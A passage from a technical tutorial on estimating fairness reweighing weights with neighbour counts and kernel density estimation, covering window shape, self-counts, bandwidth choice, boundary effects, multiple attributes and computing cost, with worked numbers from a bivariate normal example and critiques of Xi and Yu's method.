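
"Within r on both" describes a square around the person. Most software instead uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which makes the neighbourhood a circle. The shape affects the weights because counting neighbours estimates the average density over the neighbourhood rather than the density at the point, and the ratio works best when all three densities are averaged in the same way.

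The variance, along one axis, of a point placed at random in the window measures how much the window smooths the density along that axis. This variance is r²/3 for an interval from −r to r and for a square with sides of length 2r. For a circle of radius r it is only r²/4, because a circle has little area near its left and right extremes. A circle therefore smooths the joint density less than the intervals smooth the two single densities.

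If A and Y are independent, the share of people in a square equals the product of the shares in its two intervals, whatever the radius. In a large sample every weight is then 1, as it should be. This isn't true of a circle. For two independent standard normal variables and a radius of 1, the circle's weights are 0.93 at (0, 0) and 1.19 at (2, 2), even after allowing for its smaller area. With a radius of 0.5, they are 0.98 and 1.06. The circle's weights would therefore distort data that needed no correction, although only slightly at the smaller radius.

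The square also helps where a variable has a hard limit, such as a share of residents, which can't fall below 0%. For a town at the limit, half of the interval on A is empty, so N_a underestimates the density. The same half of the square is also empty, so N_ay is too low by about the same factor, and the two errors largely cancel.

The circle is still more accurate than the square at some points. At (2, −2) in the normal example, the true weight is 13.2. With a radius of 0.5 and unlimited data, the square gives 8.2 and the circle gives 9.8, because most of the error there comes from smoothing the joint density, and the square smooths it more. The reason to prefer the square is that it leaves independent data unchanged, which is a minimum requirement for a correction.

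The neighbourhood in scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.NearestNeighbors* is a circle by default, but the distance setting can be changed. The Chebyshev distance, which is the larger of the two differences, gives a square. Xi and Yu used Euclidean distance, which gives a circle.

### A fixed number of neighbours instead of a fixed radius

A fixed radius catches many people in the middle of the data and few at the edges. The nearest-neighbour method instead fixes a number k and widens the window around each person until it holds k others. The density estimate is then k divided by the product of n and the window's size. NED's *The nearest neighbour method*, from the same textbook, gives √n as a typical k and explains that the wider windows reduce noise in the tails. However, the estimate is not a proper density, because its tails die away so slowly that the total probability is infinite.

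A more immediate problem for reweighing is that using the same k for A, for Y and for the pair gives windows of very different widths. Among 1,000 people from the normal example, the radius that contains 30 neighbours of a person at the centre is about 0.04 on A alone, but 0.21 on both variables together. The joint density is then an average over a window more than five times as wide as those for the single densities.

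Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, faced this problem in a closely related task. Mutual information is a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. It is the average of log( p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y)) ). The fraction inside the logarithm is one divided by the true weight. They argue that estimating the three densities with the same number of neighbours k would use different distances, so the biases would not cancel.

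*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) describes their solution in three steps. The first is to find the distance from a person to the kth nearest neighbour on both variables together. The second is to count the people within that distance on the first variable alone, and the third is to do the same for the second variable. In the simpler of their two versions, the neighbourhood is a square, so all three windows have the same width. In tests on independent data, their estimates of mutual information were zero to within statistical error for every distribution they tried. They conjecture that this result is exact but have no proof.

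The same idea can be used to estimate weights. If each person's radius is the distance to their kth joint neighbour, the formula becomes N_a N_y / (nk), with N_a and N_y counted within that distance. Every weight is then based on the same number of joint neighbours, so with k = 10 the relative sampling error is around 32% everywhere. However, the extreme weights are still inaccurate, because the wider windows they need reduce variance but add bias. In a sample of 997 from the normal example, the window around (2, −2) has to extend about 1.1 in each direction to include ten others, and the estimated weight is about 3.2 instead of 13.2.

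### Units

The points that fall within a given radius depend on the units of both variables. If A is age in years and Y is a rate between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 means six months on one axis and half the scale on the other. The usual solution is to standardise both variables, measuring each in standard deviations from its mean, so that the same radius covers a comparable range of each.

Xi and Yu report a radius of 0.5, chosen by cross-validation. They mention standardising only for their kernel version, so the radius could apply to either raw or standardised variables, and the two readings lead to very different weights. One of their datasets has 5,000 simulated people whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. The outcome is jump height, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, judging by the prediction errors they report.

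| | Radius of 0.5 in original units | Radius of 0.5 after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Outcome | 0.5, or about 2.3 standard deviations | 0.11 |

In the original units, nearly everyone is a neighbour on Y, so N_y is close to n and N_ay is close to N_a. With a square neighbourhood, almost every weight is then close to 1 and reweighing has almost no effect. With a circle, the weights would vary with the outcome but hardly at all with age, so they could not remove the dependence between outcome and age. On the crime data, where both variables run from 0 to 1, the window would be as wide as the whole scale, and the weights would be about as coarse as those from a few wide bins.

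Xi and Yu probably standardised for this version as well. On the simulated data, their neighbour weights improved separation for age almost as much as weights from the exact densities did, which is hard to explain if nearly all the weights were equal. Their tests on categorical data can't show whether they standardised, because the weights are the same either way. When A and Y are both coded 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 includes exactly the people in the same category, and the formula reproduces Kamiran and Calders' weights. Standardising puts the two categories at least two standard deviations apart, so the radius still includes the same people. Anyone reproducing the work can look for the scaling step in the code that Xi and Yu link to.

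Standardising doesn't help much with a very skewed variable. With income, for example, a few huge values inflate the standard deviation, so most people fall within one radius of each other. Kraskov and colleagues advise transforming such variables to spread their values more evenly. On one skewed distribution, their method failed on the raw variables but gave excellent results after they took logarithms of both. Such a transformation changes how well a fixed radius can estimate the weight, but not the true weight, because stretching an axis changes the variable's own density and the joint density by the same factor.

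Replacing each value with its rank goes further and spreads the people evenly along each axis, but it has the same weakness in the tails as quantile bins.

If ages are rounded to whole years, a radius of six months includes only people of exactly the same age, which brings back the counting failure. With a radius of five years, many people lie exactly on the boundary. scikit-learn includes them, so the window covers eleven ages, while Xi and Yu's formula requires a distance strictly less than the radius, so it covers nine. With a radius of 5.5 years, nobody lies on the boundary and both rules cover the same eleven ages.

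### Constant factors

Xi and Yu define the density at a point as the raw number of neighbours, without dividing by the sample size or the area of the window. Taken literally, their weight is N_a N_y / N_ay. This gives 3,000 instead of 3 for the person with counts of 200, 150 and 10. Every weight is too large by the same factor, which is n for a square neighbourhood and about 1.27n for a circle, since a circle covers 79% of the square around it.

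The factor doesn't affect the fit in ordinary least squares, because multiplying the weighted sum of squared errors by 1,000 doesn't change which coefficients minimise it. Xi and Yu used plain linear regression for their main experiments, so those results don't depend on the factor.

The factor matters in the many other models that penalise large coefficients. The penalty doesn't grow with the weights, so multiplying the weights by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 1,000. scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* describes the same imbalance when the number of examples changes, because adding examples increases the sum of the errors but not the penalty. Someone comparing weighted and unweighted versions of a penalised model could therefore mistake the effect of a weaker penalty for an effect of reweighing.

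Tree models can have a second setting that depends on the scale of the weights. XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, does not make a split that leaves a branch with less than a minimum total weight, which is 1 by default. For regression with squared error and unweighted data, this is a minimum number of examples. Someone who sets it to 20 expects at least 20 average people in each branch. If the weights are 1,000 times too large, one average person is enough, and the trees can fit individual records. XGBoost also has a penalty, with a default strength of 1, that halves the correction a tree makes for a lone example of weight 1 but reduces it by only 0.1% if the example has weight 1,000.

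The opposite mistake is to rescale the weights to sum to 1. The branches of any split then share a total weight of only 1, which is too little for XGBoost to split the data at all with its default settings.

Dividing all the weights by their mean prevents both problems. Rescaling would also hide a mean far below 1, which is a warning sign, so it is best to compute the weights with the correct constant and check their mean first.

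### The self-count

Each person is at distance zero from themselves, so a count of everyone within the radius includes the person at the centre. N_ay is therefore at least 1, and the weight is always finite. This self-count also lowers the weights of people in sparse regions.

The table shows the size of the effect for a square neighbourhood with a radius of 0.5, in the normal example with a correlation of 0.4. The sample has 997 people, as many as the half of the crime data that Xi and Yu used to train their models. The last column uses the expected counts for the first two positions and, for the other two, assumes that the person is alone in the square.

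| Position (a, y) | True weight | Estimate with unlimited data | Other people expected in the square | Estimate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 157 | 0.93 |
| (1, −1) | 1.79 | 1.59 | 37 | 1.56 |
| (2, −2) | 13.2 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| (3, −3) | 370 | 138 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |

One extra person among dozens hardly changes the weight in the first two rows, but the self-count matters a great deal at (2, −2). A person there has about 61 people within the radius on each variable, counting themselves, and about a 64% chance of being alone in the square. If they are alone, the weight is 61 × 61 / 997, or about 3.7. It can't go much higher, because N_ay can't be less than 1, and a second person in the square would halve it to about 1.9. Smoothing alone would have reduced the weight from 13.2 to 8.2, and the self-count accounts for the rest of the reduction.

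At (3, −3) the method lowers the weight when it should raise it. This person should count for 370 average people, but only about seven people are within the radius on each variable, so the weight is 7 × 7 / 997, or 0.05. Somebody with no neighbours on either variable gets a weight of 1/n, as in the counting failure. The method therefore raises the weights of moderately unusual combinations and nearly discards the most extreme ones.

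Whether that is a fault depends on the record. If the record is a data-entry error, a weight of 0.05 does far less harm than a weight of 370, and the low maximum also keeps the effective sample size up. If it is a real person of a kind that the data underrepresent, the method has down-weighted someone it was supposed to emphasise. The weights look well behaved in both cases, so a moderate maximum isn't evidence that the true weights are moderate.

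The alternative is a leave-one-out estimate, which excludes the person from all three counts. This removes the upward bias in the joint density, but in about 64% of samples a person at (2, −2) would then have a joint count of zero and an infinite weight. Replacing the zero with 1 makes the weight finite and about the same as the self-count would have given. A larger radius makes zeros less common and increases the smoothing.

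Xi and Yu's formula counts each person as their own neighbour, since a distance of zero is less than any radius. In scikit-learn, a neighbour search fitted to the data leaves each person out of their own count if no query points are given, but includes them if the same data is passed in again as the query points. Mixing the two forms is worse than using either one consistently. For instance, if only the joint count leaves people out, someone with one other person in their square gets about twice the weight they would get if every count included them.

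## Estimating the weights with kernel density estimation

Counting neighbours includes a person just inside the radius fully and a person just outside it not at all. Kernel density estimation (KDE) makes this cutoff gradual by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each person's data point and averaging the bumps. Nearby people therefore add a lot to the density and distant people add little, so the weights change smoothly with A and Y. The analyst still has to choose the bandwidth h, which is the width of the bumps.

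### The procedure

The first step is to standardise both variables. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, which has the shape of the normal curve:

K(u) = exp(−u² / 2) / √(2π)

The estimated density of A at a value a, written with a hat, is

p̂(a) = (1 / nh) Σ K((a − aᵢ) / h)

where the sum runs over all n people. The formula for p̂(y) is the same with Y in place of A. For the pair, each person's bump is the product of a bump in A and a bump in Y:

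p̂(a, y) = (1 / nh²) Σ K((a − aᵢ) / h) K((y − yᵢ) / h)

The analyst evaluates all three density estimates at each person's own values and takes the ratio, w = p̂(a) p̂(y) / p̂(a, y). The divisor is h for one variable and h² for two. Using h for the joint density would multiply every weight by 1/h.

Most of the constants cancel in the ratio, leaving the formula from the previous section with partial counts in place of whole ones:

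w = S_a S_y / (n S_ay)

Here S_a is the sum of exp(−d² / 2h²) over everyone, where d is the distance on A. A person at distance h counts as 0.61, at 2h as 0.14 and at 3h as 0.01. S_y is the same sum with distance on Y, and S_ay uses the straight-line distance on A and Y together.

Xi and Yu use a Gaussian kernel with h = 0.2 on standardised variables, which corresponds to three years of age in their simulated data. A bandwidth is not directly comparable to a radius, because a Gaussian kernel also gives weight to points farther away than h. A flat window of radius r has variance r²/3 and a Gaussian kernel has variance h², so h = 0.2 smooths about as much as a radius of 0.35.

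### One bandwidth for all three densities

Suppose we add independent normal noise with standard deviation h to everyone's A and Y. With unlimited data, KDE gives exactly the densities of this blurred data. If all three estimates use the same h, they describe the same blurred data, and the weights are the true weights for it. Independent variables stay independent when blurred, so their weights correctly approach 1 as the sample grows.

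Tuning each density separately breaks this link. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) shows that the best bandwidth for a density depends on the number of variables. For 1,000 people and independent normal variables, it is about 0.27 for one variable and 0.32 for two. With those bandwidths and unlimited data, the weights would be 1.03 at (0, 0) and 0.93 at (2, 2), although every weight should be 1. An automatic method can choose bandwidths that differ much more. With 0.2 for each single variable and 0.5 for the pair, the weights at the same points would be 1.20 and 0.63.

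More accurate estimates of p(a) and p(y) can make the weights less accurate. At (2, −2) in the normal example with a correlation of 0.4, the true weight is 13.2, and KDE with h = 0.2 for all three densities gives 10.2 with unlimited data. Smoothing raises all three densities in the tails, so their errors partly cancel in the weight. Replacing p̂(a) and p̂(y) with the exact densities removes this cancellation and lowers the weight to 9.1. Kraskov and colleagues matched their neighbour distances so that errors would partly cancel in the same way.

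The same constraint applies when forecasters estimate the density of a next value given earlier ones. *Specific Differential Entropy Rate Estimation for Continuous-Valued Time Series* (2016) uses the same bandwidths in the joint density and in the density it is divided by, since otherwise the conditional density would not integrate to 1. *Taking Band-Limited Maximum Likelihood to High Dimensions* (2026) fits densities by another method, for which the single-variable density implied by the joint fit can differ from the one fitted directly, even when the settings are shared. With the kernels above, the two always agree because integrating p̂(a, y) over y gives exactly p̂(a).

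### How much correlation the smoothing leaves

In the normal example, one can calculate exactly how much dependence remains with unlimited data. Let S be the covariance matrix of A and Y, with 1 on the diagonal and r off it. Blurring adds h² to each variance, so each blurred variable has variance 1 + h² and the blurred pair has covariance matrix S + h²I, where I is the identity matrix.

The weighted density is the true joint density times the two blurred single densities, divided by the blurred joint density. A normal density centred on zero is proportional to exp(−vᵀPv / 2), where v is the pair (a, y) and P is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying such densities adds their precision matrices and dividing subtracts them. The weighted density is therefore also normal, with precision matrix

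P = S⁻¹ − (S + h²I)⁻¹ + I / (1 + h²)

Along the directions a + y and a − y, the matrix S acts as the plain numbers 1 + r and 1 − r. The precision in each direction is

P₊ = 1/(1 + r) − 1/(1 + r + h²) + 1/(1 + h²)

P₋ = 1/(1 − r) − 1/(1 − r + h²) + 1/(1 + h²)

and the correlation in the weighted data is (P₋ − P₊) / (P₋ + P₊). For r = 0.4 and h = 0.2, P₊ is 0.981 and P₋ is 1.066, so the remaining correlation is 0.085 / 2.047, or about 0.04.

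| Bandwidth h | Radius with the same smoothing | Correlation left from 0.4 | Correlation left from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

For small h, the remaining correlation is roughly 2rh² / (1 − r²)², so halving the bandwidth cuts it to about a quarter. This matches Chen's general rule that the bias of a density estimate grows with h². However, the variance of the joint density estimate grows with 1/(nh²), so halving the bandwidth makes the variance about four times as large. A bandwidth that works at one correlation may be too wide at another. At h = 0.2, the remaining correlation is about four times as large when r = 0.7 as when r = 0.4.

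Normal densities are smooth, which favours KDE, but abrupt relationships are harder for it to capture. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki tested a measure of dependence that KDE computes from the same three densities. They used four artificial datasets of 500 pairs in which one variable completely determined the other, so the measure should have been 1. It was below 1 on the two datasets where the relationship jumped or oscillated rapidly. Weights from KDE will probably miss such patterns too, because the bumps average over them.

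### A person with nobody nearby

With a finite sample, a narrow bandwidth causes a stronger form of the self-count problem from the previous section. Each person's own bump peaks where the density is evaluated, and it adds 1 to each of the three partial counts.

Take a person at (2, −2) in a sample of 997, with h = 0.2. The other 996 people are expected to add 28.5 to the count on each variable, but only 0.08 to the joint count. Including the person's own bump, the weight is

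29.5 × 29.5 / (997 × 1.08) ≈ 0.8

This person's true weight is 13.2, but their estimated weight is less than 1. Their own kernel contributes 93% of the estimated joint density.

The table gives the same calculation at four positions. The last column is the standard deviation across samples of the joint density estimate without the person's own bump, divided by the estimate's average.

| Position (a, y) | True weight | Estimate with unlimited data | Estimate in the sample, own bump included | Sampling error of the joint density |
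|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 11% |
| (1, −1) | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 23% |
| (2, −2) | 13.2 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 230% |
| (3, −3) | 370 | 206 | 0.01 | 10,000% |

A leave-one-out estimate takes no extra computing here, because it only means subtracting 1 from each count:

w = (S_a − 1)(S_y − 1) / ((n − 1)(S_ay − 1))

With the expected counts, the weight at (2, −2) becomes 28.5 × 28.5 / (996 × 0.08), or about 10. But real samples rarely have the expected joint count of 0.08. Most have almost nobody near that point, and a few have somebody very close. If one other person supplies the whole joint count, the weight depends on how far away that person is:

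| Distance to the nearest other person | Leave-one-out weight at (2, −2) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 2,400 |

In about three samples out of four, nobody else is within 0.5, so the leave-one-out weight is usually too high, often by a factor of ten or more. Gaussian kernels never reach zero, so the program returns a weight in the thousands or millions, whereas a flat window might make it stop with a division by zero.

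Neither version is reliable for isolated people. Including the person's own bump nearly removes them from the training data, while leaving it out can let one of them dominate the model. Capping the leave-one-out weights prevents this dominance, but the analyst then sets the largest weights by hand. A wider bandwidth reduces both problems but adds bias. With h = 0.5, the sampling error of the joint density falls from 230% to 36%. At the expected counts, the weight at (2, −2) is then 2.9 with the person's own bump and 4.3 without it.

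### Why a ratio is harder to estimate than a density

At (2, −2), the blurred joint density is 0.00032. Suppose the estimate from a sample is off by 0.0002 and the other two densities are correct. If the estimate is too high, the weight falls from 10.2 to 6.3, and if it is too low, the weight rises to 27. At (0, 0), where the joint density is 0.166, the same error changes the weight by about 0.1%.

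An error of 0.0002 is negligible by the usual standards for a density estimate, such as the average squared error. Those standards depend mostly on places where the density is high, so an estimate can do well by them and still give poor weights. Xi and Yu found a correlation of about 0.99 between the estimated and true densities on their simulated data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. That is good evidence that the estimated densities are accurate, but much weaker evidence that the weights of unusual people are.

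Researchers in other fields have reached the same conclusion. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) seeks weights that make records from private employment agencies representative. It rejects dividing one kernel density estimate by another because the division amplifies errors, particularly where the denominator is small. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) makes the same point and adds that the problem grows with the number of variables. Both use methods that estimate the ratio directly, which a later section covers. The case for abandoning KDE is weaker with one attribute and one outcome than with dozens of variables, and the errors are then mostly limited to the tails.

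### The shape of the kernel

The best kernel for estimating a single density is the Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola. The Gaussian is about 95% as efficient and the flat kernel about 93%, so a flat kernel needs roughly 8% more data to reach the same accuracy. Chen says that the choice of kernel matters so little that most of the literature ignores it. The bandwidth matters far more. In the normal example, increasing h from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the remaining correlation.

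Another advantage of the Gaussian for reweighing is that the product of two Gaussian bumps is round, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between a square and a circle. The product of two parabolas isn't round, and a program that applies the parabola to straight-line distance will slightly distort the weights for independent data.

### Shares that stop at 0 and 1

A bump centred near 0% extends below 0%, where no town can have a value. At 0%, about half of the estimated density is lost this way, so the estimate of a flat density is about half its true height there. Several corrections exist, but most were designed for estimating a single density and behave differently in a ratio.

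The simplest correction divides each estimate by the part of the bump that lies inside the limits. *GetDist* (2019), the documentation of a Python package for density estimates, explains that this removes the largest part of the error. However, it doesn't change the weights, because it divides p̂(a) and p̂(a, y) by the same number. Another correction, reflection, adds a mirror image of the data on the other side of the limit. It doubles both densities at the edge, so it doesn't change the weight there either. For independent data, correcting only the density of A would wrongly give towns at the edge a weight of 2 instead of 1.

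The remaining error comes from one-sided averaging. A town with no Black residents has neighbours on only one side, and if the density is roughly flat, their kernel-weighted average distance is 0.8h. If the share of Black residents has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and h is 0.2 standard deviations, the town gets roughly the weight of a town where 4% of residents are Black.

Three other corrections can reduce this error:

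- **Linear boundary kernels** change shape near the edge to cancel the one-sided error. They can produce negative densities, and therefore negative weights, which most training software rejects.
- **A logit transformation** stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It is undefined at exactly 0 and 1, so the analyst has to move those values by an arbitrary amount.
- **Beta kernels** stay within the limits and become narrower near them. They average over fewer towns there, which increases the variance, and the resulting density doesn't integrate to exactly 1.

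In *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) compared three of these methods on variables from the crime data that Xi and Yu used. Each method's score was its average estimated density at towns left out of the fit, so higher is better. All three methods used quick bandwidth formulas.

| Variable | Beta kernel | Reflection | Logit transformation |
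|---|---|---|---|
| Children in two-parent households | 1.376 | 1.394 | 1.316 |
| Population in poverty | 1.583 | 1.532 | 1.522 |
| Vacant housing that is boarded up | 2.203 | 2.525 | 1.859 |

Hallberg Szabadváry describes the beta kernel as theoretically superior, but reflection scored higher on two of the three variables. For reweighing, these scores are only indirect evidence, because reflection improves the density at the edge without improving the weight. If many towns are exactly at the limit, they are better handled as repeated values.

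### Repeated values and categories

Suppose 30% of people have no income. KDE replaces the spike at zero with a bump that gets taller as h shrinks. This does little harm to the weights of people in the spike, because the extra height appears in both p̂(a) and p̂(a, y) and largely cancels. It does more harm to the weights of people close to the spike. If someone's income is 0.3 standard deviations above zero and the density of other incomes there is 0.3, the spike supplies about 40% of the estimated density when h is 0.2. Their weight then partly reflects how the outcome is distributed among people with no income.

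The remedy, as with bins, is to treat the spike as a category. Everyone in it gets the weight p̂(y) / p̂(y | spike), where the denominator is estimated only from people in the spike, and the kernels for A apply only to the others. The drawbacks are that each density is estimated from fewer people and that the weight can jump between an income of zero and an income of one dollar.

The same approach can handle top-coded values, such as incomes recorded as "$200,000 or more". But the weights can make the outcome independent only of the recorded income, so any relation between the outcome and actual income above the limit remains.

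A binary attribute takes only two values. After standardising, these are so far apart that with h = 0.2, a person in one category adds about 10⁻²² as much to the density estimate for the other category as a person in that category does. KDE therefore reproduces simple counts, as the neighbour method does. In Xi and Yu's tests on credit and heart-disease data with gender as the attribute, the kernel version and ordinary reweighing gave identical results to three decimal places.

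Wide kernels mix the categories. For the ten job applicants in the first section, the weight of an accepted woman is 1.5 whether computed by counting or with h = 0.2, but 1.26 with h = 1. Matching categories exactly and using kernels only for the continuous variables avoids this mixing at any bandwidth.

### Long tails

A single bandwidth cannot suit both the middle and the tails of a skewed variable such as income. An adaptive bandwidth is wider where there are fewer people. Chen describes one version in which the bandwidth depends on the point where the density is evaluated, and another in which each person's kernel has its own bandwidth.

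With the first version, the analyst can choose a bandwidth for each person and use it in all three counts. If the outcome and the sensitive attribute are independent, the weights are still 1 in a large sample. However, as with a fixed number of neighbours, this adds bias where the true weights are largest.

In the second version, using the same width for a person's bump in all three estimates keeps the single densities consistent with the joint density. But if the widths depend on both A and Y, the blurring can create some dependence between them, so independent data no longer get weights of exactly 1.

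Transforming the variables, as in the previous section, is often simpler. Logarithms need positive values, while ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, work for any continuous variable. Faugeras (2007), in *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation*, uses the fact that a joint density is the product of the two single densities and a third term, the copula density c, which is the joint density of the ranks. Dividing shows that the true weight is

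w(a, y) = 1 / c(rank of a, rank of y)

so only one density has to be estimated. In Faugeras's own problem, estimating the density of Y given A, this removes the division altogether. In reweighing, c is still in the denominator, so rare combinations remain difficult.

Ranks are also bounded by 0 and 1 on both variables, so the leak at the edges returns. If the analyst sets the single densities to exactly 1 and leaves the leak in c uncorrected, independent data get weights of about 2 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Estimating the densities of the ranks with the same kernel cancels this error.

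### Several attributes at once

To make the outcome independent of several attributes together, such as the shares of Black, white and Asian residents, the analyst replaces p(a) with the joint density of the three shares and p(a, y) with the joint density of the shares and the outcome. Each added variable adds one more factor of K and one more h in the divisor, but leaves far fewer people near any given point.

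For 997 people, independent standard normal variables and h = 0.2, the other people's partial count at the very centre of the data is:

| Variables in the joint density | Partial count from the 996 others |
|---|---|
| One attribute and the outcome | 38 |
| Two attributes and the outcome | 7.5 |
| Three attributes and the outcome | 1.5 |

With three attributes, a person's own bump makes up about 40% of the joint density even at the best possible position. Further from that position, a person may have no close match on the three attributes, even among people with different outcomes. S_a and S_ay are then both close to 1, and the weight is about S_y/n. This is the second counting failure from the first section, with A and Y swapped.

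Correlated attributes fill less space, so real data can be less sparse than this. Xi and Yu weighted the crime data for all three shares together. They used linear regressions to measure how much the predictions revealed about each share beyond what the true crime rate did. With kernel weights, this fell from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share. With neighbour weights, it fell to about 0.05 for both. The proportion of variation in crime that the model explained also fell, from 63.5% to 49.3% with kernel weights and to 52.9% with neighbour weights. The weights evidently helped, although linear regressions can miss nonlinear dependence.

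For the Asian share, the measure was 0.002 both before and after weighting. Including an attribute like this can still harm the estimate. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (2021) points out that a variable can be irrelevant to a ratio of densities and still matter to both densities. The analyst then has to estimate its effect twice, even though it cancels in the ratio. Dropping such an attribute leaves fewer dimensions for the data to cover, but loses any dependence that appears only in combination with the other attributes.

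Widening the bandwidth also helps but increases bias. More data helps slowly. With the best bandwidth, halving the typical error of a density estimate takes about 8 times as many people for two variables and 16 times as many for four.

### Computing time

A direct calculation compares every person with every other, so ten times as many people take a hundred times as long. The 1,994 communities in the crime data require about 4 million comparisons, which take a fraction of a second. The 22,407 students in another of Xi and Yu's datasets require about 500 million, and storing them all at once takes 4 gigabytes. Storing the comparisons for a million people would take 8 terabytes. Binning needs only one pass through the data.

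Processing the data in blocks solves the memory problem but doesn't shorten the running time. To save some time, the program can calculate the bumps for A and Y once and multiply them to get the joint bumps. *Taking Band-Limited Maximum Likelihood to High Dimensions* uses the same method for its own estimator.

Faster methods approximate the density by grouping distant people together, ignoring them, or first moving everyone to the nearest point on a fine grid. The errors are usually tiny compared with the densities in the middle of the data, but may not be compared with a joint density of 0.00032. If a program lets the user set a tolerance, it should be relative to the density at each point. Recalculating the largest weights exactly is a quick way to check the approximation.

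Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation can take longer than computing the weights, because the program repeats the calculation for each candidate bandwidth. On the crime data, Hallberg Szabadváry found that this search took 13 to 15 seconds per variable with beta kernels and 72 to 88 seconds with reflection, while the quick formulas took about 0.0002 seconds or less.

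## Choosing the bin width, radius or bandwidth, and checking the weights

Bins, neighbour counts and kernels each have a smoothing parameter, and a poor value can leave the outcome almost as dependent on the sensitive attribute as it was before weighting. Statisticians have well-tested rules for choosing this parameter, but the rules are designed for estimating densities accurately. Good weights often need a narrower window than the rules give, except in the tails, where they need a wider one.

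### How fast the errors shrink

Take a histogram with bins of width b on each of d variables. The density usually slopes within a bin, so the bin's average is too high at one end and too low at the other, by an amount proportional to b. The number of people in a bin is proportional to n bᵈ, which makes the variance of the estimate proportional to 1/(n bᵈ). Leaving out constants, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

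b² + 1/(n bᵈ)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are of similar size, which happens when b shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)). The error then falls as n^(−2/(d+2)).

A window centred on the point has a smaller bias because, where the density slopes, the excess on one side cancels the shortfall on the other, leaving only the effect of curvature. The bias is then proportional to h², so the squared bias is proportional to h⁴ and the best error falls as n^(−4/(d+4)). The flat window of the neighbour method is also centred, so it has the same rate as a Gaussian kernel.

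| | Bins | Flat or Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | proportional to b | proportional to h² |
| Variance | proportional to 1/(n bᵈ) | proportional to 1/(n hᵈ) |
| Best mean squared error, one variable | n^(−2/3) | n^(−4/5) |
| Best mean squared error, the pair (A, Y) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) |

*Estimating energy levels from lattice QCD correlation functions using a transfer matrix* (2024), a physics paper that compares bins and kernels, gives the same convergence rates for one variable. It also states that, under weak assumptions, no other non-parametric method converges faster than the kernel method. For the joint density of the outcome and the sensitive attribute, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many people with bins and 8 times as many with kernels.

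These rates overstate the disadvantage of bins for reweighing. The errors at opposite ends of a cell have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when we add up the dependence over the whole cell. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.4, halving the bin width from 1 to 0.5 cut the remaining correlation from 0.07 to 0.02. Halving a bandwidth also cuts it to roughly a quarter. The slower rate matters more for individual people near the edges of a cell.

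### Too little smoothing and too much

The weights are all equal at both extremes of smoothing (see the first section), so they correct nothing. This is also true for kernels if the estimates include the self-count and all values are distinct. As the bandwidth grows from zero, the residual dependence therefore falls from its original level, reaches a minimum and rises again. The effective sample size is 100% at both extremes, so it can't be used to detect either.

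The table shows both problems for 997 people in the normal example with a correlation of 0.4. The last two columns give the share of the estimated joint density that comes from a person's own bump.

| Bandwidth h | Correlation left with unlimited data | Own share at (0, 0) | Own share at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 27% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
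| 1 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A bandwidth near 0.01 causes a problem that is easier to miss. Each person's own bump then supplies at least 90% of the joint density, but people in the middle of the data still have about ten neighbours on each single variable. The weight is therefore roughly S_a S_y / n, a function of A multiplied by a function of Y. Weights of this form can't remove the dependence between A and Y, and only increase the influence of people whose A and Y values are both common.

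The weighted correlation still falls, from 0.40 to 0.22 if the weights are exactly proportional to p(a) p(y), because the standard deviation of each variable shrinks from 1 to 0.69 and a narrower range lowers a correlation. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would think that the weights had removed about half of the dependence between A and Y. Comparing the standard deviations of A and Y before and after weighting reveals the mistake.

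### Rules of thumb

OpenTURNS's *Kernel smoothing*, the documentation of a statistics library, lists Silverman's rule for one variable and Scott's rule for several. For standardised normal data and a Gaussian kernel, the best bandwidth is about 1.06 n^(−1/5) for one variable and n^(−1/6) for two. With 997 people, these formulas give the 0.27 and 0.32 in the previous section. The online textbook chapter *Bandwidth selection* includes a version for data with outliers that measures spread by the smaller of the standard deviation and a rescaled interquartile range.

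The matching rule for a two-variable histogram is a bin width of 3.49 n^(−1/4), or 0.62. This makes about ten bins for each variable across six standard deviations, so a cell holds about ten people on average, but a cell in the middle holds about 60 and many corner cells are empty. Histogram rules built into software are usually for one variable. Scott's one-variable rule gives a width of 0.35, which would leave only three or four people per cell on average in a two-variable grid.

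In the normal example, these kernel rules smooth too much for reweighing. With h = 0.32 and unlimited data, reweighing reduces a correlation of 0.4 only to 0.09, and one of 0.7 only to 0.30. This is partly because the two-variable rule assumes uncorrelated variables. The best bandwidths for the joint density are 0.29 when the original correlation is 0.4 and 0.23 when it is 0.7, but they still leave correlations of 0.08 and 0.20.

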